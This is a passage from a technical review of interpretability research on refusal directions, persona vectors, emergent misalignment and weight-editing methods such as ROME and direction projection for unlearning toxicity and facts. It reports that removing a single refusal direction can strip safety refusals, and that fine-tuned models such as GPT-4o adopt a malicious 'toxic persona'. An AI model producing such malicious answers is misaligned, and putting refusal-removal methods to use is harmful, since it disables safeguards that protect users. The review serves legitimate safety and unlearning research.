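The 1.8% for Gemma is hard to reconcile with the result of Du and colleagues, who eliminated refusals in the same model by removing one safety direction. It also fits poorly with another result from Joad and colleagues, who found that removing the safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves 30% to 50% of refusals in other categories. The two teams used different prompts and took their directions from different layers, so the outcome may depend heavily on those choices. A company that tested only requests for bombs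 and malware could easily conclude that it had removed all refusals when it had removed only one kind.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found more than one direction that controls refusal, even within harmful requests. All the models it tested had sets of up to five such directions, perpendicular to each other, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controlled refusal.

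Using a sparse autoencoder, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Each direction contains some of the core, which may explain why so many directions have the same effect. Nobody has yet shown this kind of convergence for toxicity. The mixed direction worked across all 11 categories, but the evidence has a gap because the researchers built it from all 11 and didn't test it on a category they had left out.

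Like toxicity, refusal seems to have separate stages for recognising a trigger and acting on it. Joad and colleagues cite work that splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. They also cite work on refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed, so removing one part of the mechanism could activate a backup.

### Persona

A persona is a whole character, such as an evil or flattering one. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors at Anthropic in 2025. Their method needs only a description of the trait. For example, one prompt tells the model to be evil and another tells it to be harmless. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two remaining groups of answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement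 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use this vector to suppress a trait or to monitor a model for it.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to base models, extracting vectors for four traits from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors appeared after only 0.22% of the training and could still steer the finished chatbot. One trait, a rude or hostile tone, is very close to toxicity. Its vector changed during pretraining in parallel with the vector for evil, so the model may represent the two traits in related ways.

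The vectors don't work equally well on every answer or for every trait. In one test, adding the evil vector raised the average evil score by 11 points out of 100, but the standard deviation was 26.5, so it probably changed some answers drastically and left many others unchanged. The vector for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

A model can also adopt a persona without being asked. If developers fine-tune it on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text. They found the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice,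 and steered with 1,000 of them to see which changed the model's behaviour.

The strongest was a feature they call the toxic persona, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The researchers argue that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, including that character's other habits.

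Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. A feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them, presumably because a sarcastic character says false things on purpose. A persona can therefore change which facts a model states without erasing any of them, and a drop in accuracy after unlearning could also come from a change in persona.

These features are harder to recognise from the words they promote than Lee and colleagues' toxic value vectors. The top words for the toxic persona feature include "killing" and "attackers" but also "car" and "allot". Those for the sarcastic bad advice feature include "align", "preferably" and "mission", so a search for value vectors that promote swear words would miss it.

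A persona also involves more than one feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the activity of 7% to 27% of features, although a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Removing a persona might therefore change how often the model refuses.

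A chatbot's default character also corresponds to a direction in its activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation across the roles from the average for the default Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its own, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

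To keep models in character, the researchers limited how far the activations could move along this direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

$v$ is the Assistant direction, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest component along $v$ allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the stream's component along $v$ is 3, the formula adds $2v$; if the component is 7, it changes nothing. The method therefore acts only when the model has drifted, whereas subtracting a toxicity direction at the last layer penalises the same words everywhere. It was useful only when applied to several layers at once. With the best settings, harmful answers to prompts that tried to change the model's persona fell by nearly 60%, while scores for knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence barely fell.

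A persona can be far from the Assistant without being harmful. When Lu and colleagues asked a model to play an angel or a demon, the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon role made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests.

### What post-training changes

Some of these tendencies come from pretraining, but refusal comes largely from post-training. Du and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions to find out what post-training changes inside the model. They focused mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including versions whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations.

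For facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers then patched activations from the true statement into the false one to map the layers and positions in each model where activations moved the answer towards "TRUE".

Across seven datasets, the maps for the base and chat versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or more, and those for the base and supervised versions correlated about as strongly. Mistral gave similar results except on one dataset, where the supervised version mostly answered "TRUE" whatever the statement. These correlations may overstate the similarity, because the researchers had set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, and shared zeros raise the correlation. At individual positions, the Llama maps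 differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Activations can also differ between models with similar maps. Copying activations from the base model into a post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

Next they computed a truthfulness direction, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, and found that it hardly changed between the base and chat versions of Llama. A probe trained on the base version classified the chat version's activations about as accurately as a probe trained on the chat version itself, with differences of less than four percentage points on six datasets. Steering with the base version's direction also flipped the chat version's answers about as well as steering with the chat version's own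 direction.

The refusal direction did change. The researchers computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested each version's direction on the chat version of Llama:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat version | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
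| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction was almost useless in the chat version, and the same was true in Gemma. But in the small Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the chat version's own direction did. This result fits Du and colleagues' conclusion poorly, although they count Qwen as supporting it.

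Part of the change may also come from the method. The base version of Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, so comparing harmful with harmless requests may have captured its recognition of harm more than a tendency to refuse. The researchers also took the direction from a different token position in each version. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models already refuse some requests and that a chatbot's refusal direction works in its base model, which suggests that post-training strengthens an existing tendency to refuse.

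(In a fourth comparison, Du and colleagues looked at neurons that adjust how confident a model is in its next word. At least eight of the ten they identified in each base model were also among the ten in its post-trained version, so these neurons don't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence.)

Atil and colleagues use the contrast between facts and refusal to argue for separate unlearning objectives. The contrast supports their argument less than it seems to, because in the fact test the model judges a statement that already contains the answer, which isn't the same as recalling "France" from "Paris". Du and colleagues also didn't measure toxicity.

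More importantly, the facts they studied came mainly from pretraining and refusal mainly from post-training, so the difference could be due to when the model learned each. Persona vectors help separate the two explanations. Rudeness and evil are tendencies from pretraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for these traits still worked after post-training, as the truthfulness direction did. If toxicity behaves like rudeness, it belongs with facts rather than refusal in this comparison.

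That inference has some weaknesses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added their vectors to the chatbot but did not test removing them, and adding a vector can bring out a trait even if the chatbot normally uses a different one. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the evil vectors computed at most points in pretraining had almost no effect on the chatbot. A simple missing experiment is to compute a toxicity direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, then test both adding it to the chat version and removing it.

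### Which tendencies behave like toxicity

| Tendency | Effect of changing one direction | Do its vectors promote telling words? | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Reduces it by a third to a half | Some do, but few in newer models | Pretraining |
| Formality | Changes it in nine languages | About half do | Probably pretraining |
| Refusal | Can switch it almost fully on or off | Not tested | Post-training, from a weak start |
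| Persona | Brings out or restrains a character | Often not | Pretraining, though post-training sets the default |

Style resembles toxicity most closely. Its neurons are in the same late layers, it has a recognisable vocabulary, and it responds to the same interventions by about the same amount. A rude persona is also close, since rudeness and toxicity are nearly the same tendency. Other personas share the broad direction but not the vocabulary, and they affect much more of a model's behaviour. I expect a method that suppresses toxic words to work on slang too, but not on a polite persona that gives dangerous advice.

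Refusal resembles toxicity least of the three. It depends on a decision at the start of a reply and comes mostly from post-training. This helps a company that wants to remove refusal, because it probably still has the checkpoint from before post-training to compare with the altered model. There is probably no such checkpoint for toxicity. In OLMo-3, the first persona vectors appeared about as soon as the model could write coherently enough to be tested for them.

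## What the two mechanisms predict about editing weights

Suppose that recalling a fact begins with a lookup at one name, and that a tendency such as toxicity is a direction that many different prompts can reach. Each description suggests a different way to edit an MLP layer's weights. Algebra shows how each edit would affect the layer's output on other inputs, and experiments can test these predictions.

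An MLP layer's output is the sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$. If $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the value vectors $v_i$, and $k = (m_1, \ldots, m_n)$ is the list of activations, the sum is $Wk$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ the key and $Wk$ the value. This key is a pattern of activation across the whole layer, unlike the key vector $k_i$, which belongs to a single neuron.

### Erasing a fact

The woman's name produces a key $k$, and the layer's value $Wk$ includes her address. ROME replaces $W$ with a matrix $W'$ that gives a chosen new value $v$ at $k$ and changes the layer's other outputs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text and the columns of $V$ are their values, ROME minimises $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k = v$.

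The derivation assumes that $W$ was already the best fit without the new condition, so that $WKK^T = VK^T$, where $T$ marks a transpose. Adding the condition, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, gives $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ gives the update:

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

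The difference $v - Wk$ is the change you want at the woman's name, and the denominator scales it so that $W'k$ equals $v$. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, records which neurons are active, and which are active together, in ordinary text. The row vector $(C^{-1}k)^T$ determines how strongly the edit affects the layer's output for a given key. The edit has rank one, so it can only add a multiple of $\Lambda$ to that output.

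To find $k$, Meng and colleagues put 50 short random openings before the subject's name and averaged the activations at the name's last token. To find $v$, they searched for a vector that made the model give the new answer when they substituted it for the layer's output at that token. They penalized vectors that changed the model's predictions after the prompt "[subject] is a".

ROME was built to write new facts, but it can also erase one if you choose a $v$ that leads to no particular answer. The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which stops the layer from adding anything at the woman's name. This erases the model's memory of her job as well as her address, because the key depends on her name and not on the question. To keep the job, you have to choose a $v$ that includes it.

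In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) edited pairs of facts in GPT-J with MEMIT, which uses keys of the same kind. When both facts were about the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the second edit interfered with the first. The first edit therefore succeeded much less often than when the facts were about different subjects.

Other subjects can suffer too. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by

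$$W'k' - Wk' = p(k, k')\,(v - Wk), \qquad p(k, k') = \frac{k^T C^{-1} k'}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this ratio to explain why models break down after many edits. If $p$ is 0, the edit leaves the other fact unchanged, and if $p$ is 1, the other fact receives the whole change, whatever it is about. For most pairs of facts they measured, $p$ was near 0, but in the first layer of GPT-J it was 1.00 between the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

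The factor $C^{-1}$ moves the damage away from neurons that ordinary text uses heavily. In a layer with three neurons, if $C$ is the identity matrix, an edit at the key $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ shifts the output at $(1, 0, 0)$ by 60% of the change at the key itself. If ordinary text uses the first neuron much more heavily than the others, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 1, the shift at $(1, 0, 0)$ falls to 21%, but the shift at $(0, 1, 0)$ rises from 80% to 110%.

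In practice, single edits can be quite precise. Meng and colleagues replaced true facts in GPT-2 XL with false ones, then tested the model on similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. The unedited model preferred the right answer in 78.1% of these tests. The figure was 75.4% after a ROME edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

Erasing everything about a person takes many prompts. Han and colleagues put the prompts' keys in the columns of a matrix $K_f$ and the wanted changes in the columns of $R$, and add this to $W$:

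$$\Delta = R K_f^T \left(C + K_f K_f^T\right)^{-1}$$

This formula balances removal against preservation, whereas ROME requires exact removal. With $C$ the identity and one key of length 1, the formula produces only half of the wanted change. With ten prompts that share this key and the same wanted change, it produces 91%. If the prompts call for different changes, those changes can conflict and leave some facts in place, so Han and colleagues add a penalty to make the changes agree more closely.

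### Removing a direction

For a tendency, let $t$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of toxicity. The idealised edit is

$$W' = (I - tt^T)\,W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by $I - tt^T$ removes its component along $t$, as amnesic probing does to activations while the model runs. Here the change is permanent, and each value vector $v_i$ becomes $v_i - (t \cdot v_i)\,t$. No neuron in the layer can then add anything along $t$, whatever prompt activates it.

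The projection formula differs from ROME's in having no key. Both methods change $W$ by a rank-one matrix, which you can see for projection by rewriting the result as $W - t\,(W^T t)^T$. With ROME, you choose the input pattern to which the edit responds, while with projection you choose the output direction that the layer loses.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) tested a version with several directions in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. They took 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, subtracted the activations within each pair, and extracted the main directions of the differences. In GPT2-medium, they projected two of these directions out of the value matrices from layer 11 upwards. Toxicity fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose only from 29.7 to 32.5. In four larger models, average scores on seven tests of general ability changed by less than one point.

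Projecting out $t$ has the same effect whether $t$ points towards toxicity or away from it, so the method of Uppaal and colleagues works almost as well when half the pairs have swapped labels. But the layer also loses any push away from toxicity. If some of its neurons were making an insult less likely on a particular prompt, the edit could make that prompt's continuation more toxic.

An orthogonal projection like this one isn't always the gentlest way to remove a property. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every class, such as toxic and harmless texts. Let $d$ be the difference between those two averages, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations and $\mu$ their overall average. The smallest edit that makes the averages equal is then

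$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{d^T \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{d^T \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d$$

The fraction has the same form as the ratio $p$, with the activations' covariance in place of $C$. Both methods use what is common in ordinary text to make a necessary change with the least disturbance.

### A worked example

Take a layer with three neurons and three output numbers. The first two outputs carry facts and the third measures toxicity, so $t = (0, 0, 1)$. Let $C$ be the identity and

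$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The woman's name has the key $(1, 0, 0)$ and therefore the value $(3, 0, 0)$, which stands for her address. Setting $v = 0$ to erase the address gives $\Lambda = (-3, 0, 0)$, and the update changes the 3 in the top left corner to 0. Projecting out $t$ instead changes the 2 in the bottom right corner to 0.

| Prompt | Key | Original output | Address erased | Toxicity projected out |
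|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's name | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| A similar name | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1.8, 1.6, 0) | (0, 1.6, 0) | (1.8, 1.6, 0) |
| An insulting phrase | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A slur | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.6, 1.2) | (0, 1.6, 1.2) | (0, 1.6, 0) |

Erasing the address also changes the output for the similar name by $(-1.8, 0, 0)$, which is 60% of the change to the woman's own output. The insulting phrase and the slur have keys orthogonal to hers, so their outputs don't change and remain just as toxic.

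The projection removes toxicity from both of those outputs and leaves the two names unchanged. But if the information that the slur is offensive lies along $t$, the projection removes that too. The model might then be worse at screening forum posts for offensive language.

The fact edit could also remove toxicity by setting the value at the insulting phrase to zero. This would work perfectly in this layer and clear the toxicity from the slur as well, because a single neuron writes all of it. Now add a fourth neuron that also writes $(0, 0, 2)$ but is active only on a different insult. That insult's key is orthogonal to the first phrase's key, so the fact edit would leave its toxicity in place, while the projection would remove it. The advantage of projection therefore depends on toxic prompts using different neurons to write along the same direction. If they all used the same few neurons,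 either edit would work.

### When several layers contribute

Projecting $t$ out of one layer's weights affects only what that layer adds. Suppose that before the edit, the earlier layers add 2 units of toxicity to the residual stream, the layer to be edited adds 1, and a later layer adds 1. The edit lowers the total from 4 to 3.

Projecting $t$ out of every layer would bring the total to zero if all of them used the same direction. But suppose a later layer represents toxicity along another direction $s$, also of length 1, whose cosine similarity with $t$ is 0.4. Take a contribution $a\,s$ that points exactly along $s$. After you project out $t$, its component along $s$ is

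$$s \cdot (I - tt^T)(a\,s) = a\left(1 - (s \cdot t)^2\right) = 0.84\,a$$

The projection lowers it by only 16%. Even a cosine of 0.5 would lower it by 25%, and Atil and colleagues found that the cosine between toxicity directions was below 0.5 for most pairs of layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

Finding a separate direction for each layer should help, but an edit to one layer also changes the activations that later layers receive. *LEACE* therefore edits the layers in order. It finds and removes the property at the first layer, then runs the text through the edited layer before finding the property at the next one.

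### Four predictions

If the two idealised mechanisms are roughly right, experiments should find the following:

1. Editing toxic prompts one by one, as if each were a fact, leaves most other prompts just as toxic.
2. Projecting out a toxicity direction leaves most facts recoverable.
3. Editing a single layer fails to remove a tendency to which several layers contribute.
4. Damage follows the overlap between keys when you erase a fact, and the overlap between directions when you remove a tendency.

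To test whether fact edits miss a tendency, researchers need to try prompts they didn't edit, which Das and colleagues didn't do. If edits to a few dozen prompts made the model's responses to hundreds of unrelated prompts less toxic without harming its writing, the prediction would be wrong. That result would mean that toxic prompts have overlapping keys, and there would be less reason to use different methods for facts and tendencies.

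Some indirect evidence suggests that removing a direction spares other content. *LEACE* removed gender from the vectors that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies. A classifier trained on the edited vectors identified people's professions 77.3% of the time, down from 79.3%. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that erasing syntactic information in translation models only slightly reduced the accuracy of a classifier that translated single words from English to Japanese. But professions and word meanings aren't facts about particular subjects, and neither experiment removed toxicity. A proper test would project out toxicity and then check whether the model still recalls addresses, sports and capitals.

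An experiment by Uppaal and colleagues gives some support to the prediction about single layers. They projected toxic directions out of GPT2-medium's upper layers, separately and then together, and the combined effect on the probabilities of individual words was nearly the sum of the separate effects. If that holds generally, editing one layer removes only that layer's share of the tendency. A counterexample would be a tendency that disappears after an edit to one layer and does not return when users vary their prompts.

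Uppaal and colleagues also show that removing a direction that overlaps with ordinary language can make a model incoherent. Their method protects the average activation on non-toxic text, which promotes common tokens such as "and" and "the". Without this protection, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

The number of directions removed seems to matter less than how much the model uses them. *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

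### What the example leaves out

The algebra treats a layer as a fixed table of keys and values, but editing one layer changes the residual stream from which later layers compute their keys. The edit may switch neurons in those layers on or off, and because their activation functions are nonlinear, the result is hard to predict by adding up individual effects.

Layer normalisation also complicates editing because it rescales the whole stream. Normalising $(0, 3, 4)$ to length 1 gives $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. If you project out the third component first, you get $(0, 3, 0)$, which normalises to $(0, 1, 0)$. The second component has grown from 0.6 to 1, although the edit removed only the third. If the second component carried another form of toxicity, the edit would have strengthened it.

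A property may also have no direction of its own. Suppose that, along some axis, half of the toxic texts have activations at $+1$ and half at $-1$, while all harmless texts have activations at 0. Both groups average 0, so a method that compares averages finds nothing to remove. Yet a later layer could still identify the toxic texts by their distance from 0.

The example's most serious omission may be redundancy. It has no second route to a fact and no later layers that compensate for what an edit removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the loss.

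Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup has to switch on for this to happen. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the original verdict:

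$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. For 52 of the components $\gamma$ was reliably negative, so their support rose steadily as the signal fell. For example, suppose some neurons add 3 to an answer's score and a later neuron always subtracts a third of what they add. Removing the 3 also removes the subtraction of 1, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined.

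The 81 components were chosen because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so finding such opposition in 52 of them is weak evidence of how common it is in general. If it is common, it biases the tests of the predictions. Single-layer edits will remove less of a tendency than the algebra implies, and the damage to other facts will look smaller than the overlap between their keys suggests.

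## Whether knowing where something is stored tells you where to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer ROME edits, and the edits work. Their success may not confirm that the model stored the fact in that layer, because editing a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact might also change the model's answer. If so, a successful edit would be weak evidence of where the fact was stored, and knowing where it was stored would be little help in choosing where to edit.

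*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) defines the two questions separately. Localization looks for the weights associated with some information. Choosing where to edit means choosing a set of weights $S$ with a high value of

$$V(S) = J(\theta_T^S)$$

where $\theta_T^S$ is the model after $T$ steps of unlearning that update only $S$, and $J$ scores how well it forgot the target and kept the rest. Nothing in this definition mentions storage. Finding the best $S$ directly would take a full unlearning run for every candidate, so researchers need a shortcut, and localization is the obvious one. When Atil and colleagues move from different mechanisms to different places to intervene, they assume that this shortcut works.

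### Tracing and the success of an edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false answer to write in its place. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers. They then used ROME to write the false answer at nine different layers of the model's 28, and scored each edit by

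$$\frac{p'(\text{false}) - p(\text{false})}{1 - p(\text{false})}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The score is 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer.

Edits generally did not work better in layers with a large tracing effect for the fact being edited, though they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

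Those percentages slightly exaggerate the result. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer's failure, leaving almost no other variation for tracing to explain. That failure is expected because ROME changes what the layer adds at the subject's name, and after the last layer there is no attention left to carry the change to the final token.

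The finding also held where scores varied more. Hase and colleagues tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning, as well as several other tasks, including erasing a fact by making its right answer less probable. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task with no practical use.

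Edits can work in layers where tracing finds nothing. Many of the 652 facts had their largest tracing effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. Suppose layers 16, 17 and 18 each add 2 to the score of "Paris", and tracing finds them. If you edit layer 6 so that the model adds 10 to the score of "Rome", the answer changes, even if those three layers still add a total of 6 to "Paris". Tracing measures only what a layer already contributes, so it doesn't show how much an edit could make that layer contribute, which determines whether the edit succeeds.

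Tracing can therefore correctly locate where a run carries a fact and still be useless for choosing which layer to edit. It did help with choosing the token, because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

Overriding is good enough for a company correcting an outdated fact, but it may not be for the woman who wants her address removed, because the original contributions could still be in the model even when it outputs the new answer. Hase and colleagues scored edits by the model's outputs, so their experiments show that tracing doesn't predict how easily you can change an answer, but they leave open whether location matters for erasure.

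Tracing did better in LLaVA, where it ranked the MLP layers usefully, but it would have misled anyone who used it to choose between MLP and attention layers. Ko and colleagues ran the same unlearning objective on different sets of layers. Only training the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects made the model forget a good deal while keeping most other knowledge. Training the middle-ranked MLP layers made it forget too little, and training the lowest-ranked or randomly chosen layers made it forget only as it also lost what it should have kept. The attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but training them barely reduced recall.

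### The right weights against random ones

Tracing may be a bad way to find where a model stores a fact, in which case a better method would help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to test this explanation in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* Their forget set was a tenth of TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They compared three existing localization methods in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, using each to choose the 10% of MLP value vectors most relevant to the forget set. They then trained only those vectors to make the model forget the set.

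Stopping training at an arbitrary point can favour a method that forgets quickly or one that preserves more, so the researchers plotted forgetting against retention throughout training and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. Randomly chosen vectors scored 0.529 in Llama and 0.582 in OLMo2, while the best localization methods scored 0.525 and 0.542.

That could still mean that all three methods looked in the wrong place, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues built models in which they knew the right place:

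1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only. This is the model that perfect unlearning should recover.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set, so that everything new had to go there.
3. They ran unlearning twice, once on those vectors and once on an equally large random set outside them.

They did this five times for each of four objectives. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and NPO keeps only the rejected half of DPO's text pairs. These are the areas under the curve:

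| Objective | Llama, right vectors | Llama, random vectors | OLMo2, right vectors | OLMo2, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs can't prove that two conditions are equal, but the gaps are tiny and go in both directions.

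The researchers then ran a test that was more likely to show an effect of location. Objectives based only on the final output can be met in many ways, so they trained each layer's MLP output directly towards that of the model that had never seen the forget set. In Llama, the random vectors could match that model about as well as the right ones.

The MLP sum helps explain how. Suppose training on the forget set changed the value vectors of the neurons in a set $T$ by amounts $a_i$. Unlearning can change the vectors of other neurons, in a set $R$, by amounts $b_j$ that cancel the effect on a prompt:

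$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j b_j = -\sum_{i \in T} m_i a_i$$

With enough neurons in $R$, training can often nearly cancel $T$'s contribution on every prompt in the forget set. But the cancellation depends on the activations. Suppose a neuron in $T$ has an activation of 1 and adds 2 units of the woman's address. A neuron in $R$ has an activation of 0.5 on the same prompt, so changing its value vector by −4 brings the total to zero. If a reworded prompt gives activations of 1 and 0.2, the total is $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$, so 1.2 of the original 2 units remain. Zeroing the $T$ neuron's contribution would have worked for both prompts.

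So editing randomly chosen weights might work as well as editing the right ones on the training prompts, but still do worse when a user rephrases the question or somebody retrains the model. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not run a relearning test. They also left out methods that train on retain data, because a company may no longer have that data, and it could change which weights work best.

### Choosing layers by their role

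Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In their experiments, training the components that tracing selected often worked no better than training the whole model. They think this is because tracing tends to select components that extract facts, so they train the layers that look facts up instead.

Using probes, they located the lookup of an athlete's sport in layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For CounterFact, they used the MLP layers they had found by tracing back from the answer. They left attention out of the lookup set, although some heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport.

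In separate tasks, the researchers trained the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, to call every athlete in one sport a golfer, or to give new answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact facts. In a pure unlearning task, they made the model forget the sport of every basketball player without teaching it a new answer. As baselines, they trained the components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching (a fast approximation of causal tracing), random components, all MLP layers, or the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random sets had the same number of weights.

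With the prompt used in training, most of the methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice questions separated them. These are the results for forgetting basketball players:

| Weights trained | Still answers "basketball" | Other athletes correct | Picks "basketball" in multiple choice | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
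| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After attribution patching, the model never completes the sentence with "basketball" but still picks it in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers avoids this problem. Training the whole model also largely avoids it and requires no interpretability research.

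The 11% is also suspiciously low. The questions offered four sports, so a model guessing with no knowledge of these players would pick basketball about 25% of the time. A model that picks it less often may have learned to avoid the word, which is easy in this task because basketball is the right answer for every player in the forget set.

Editing the model to assign individual athletes a new sport is a harder test, because the model can't succeed by avoiding one word. Editing the lookup layers had a larger advantage on this test. In multiple choice, models edited this way gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited any other way. On CounterFact, lookup edits also carried over best to multiple choice and caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts.

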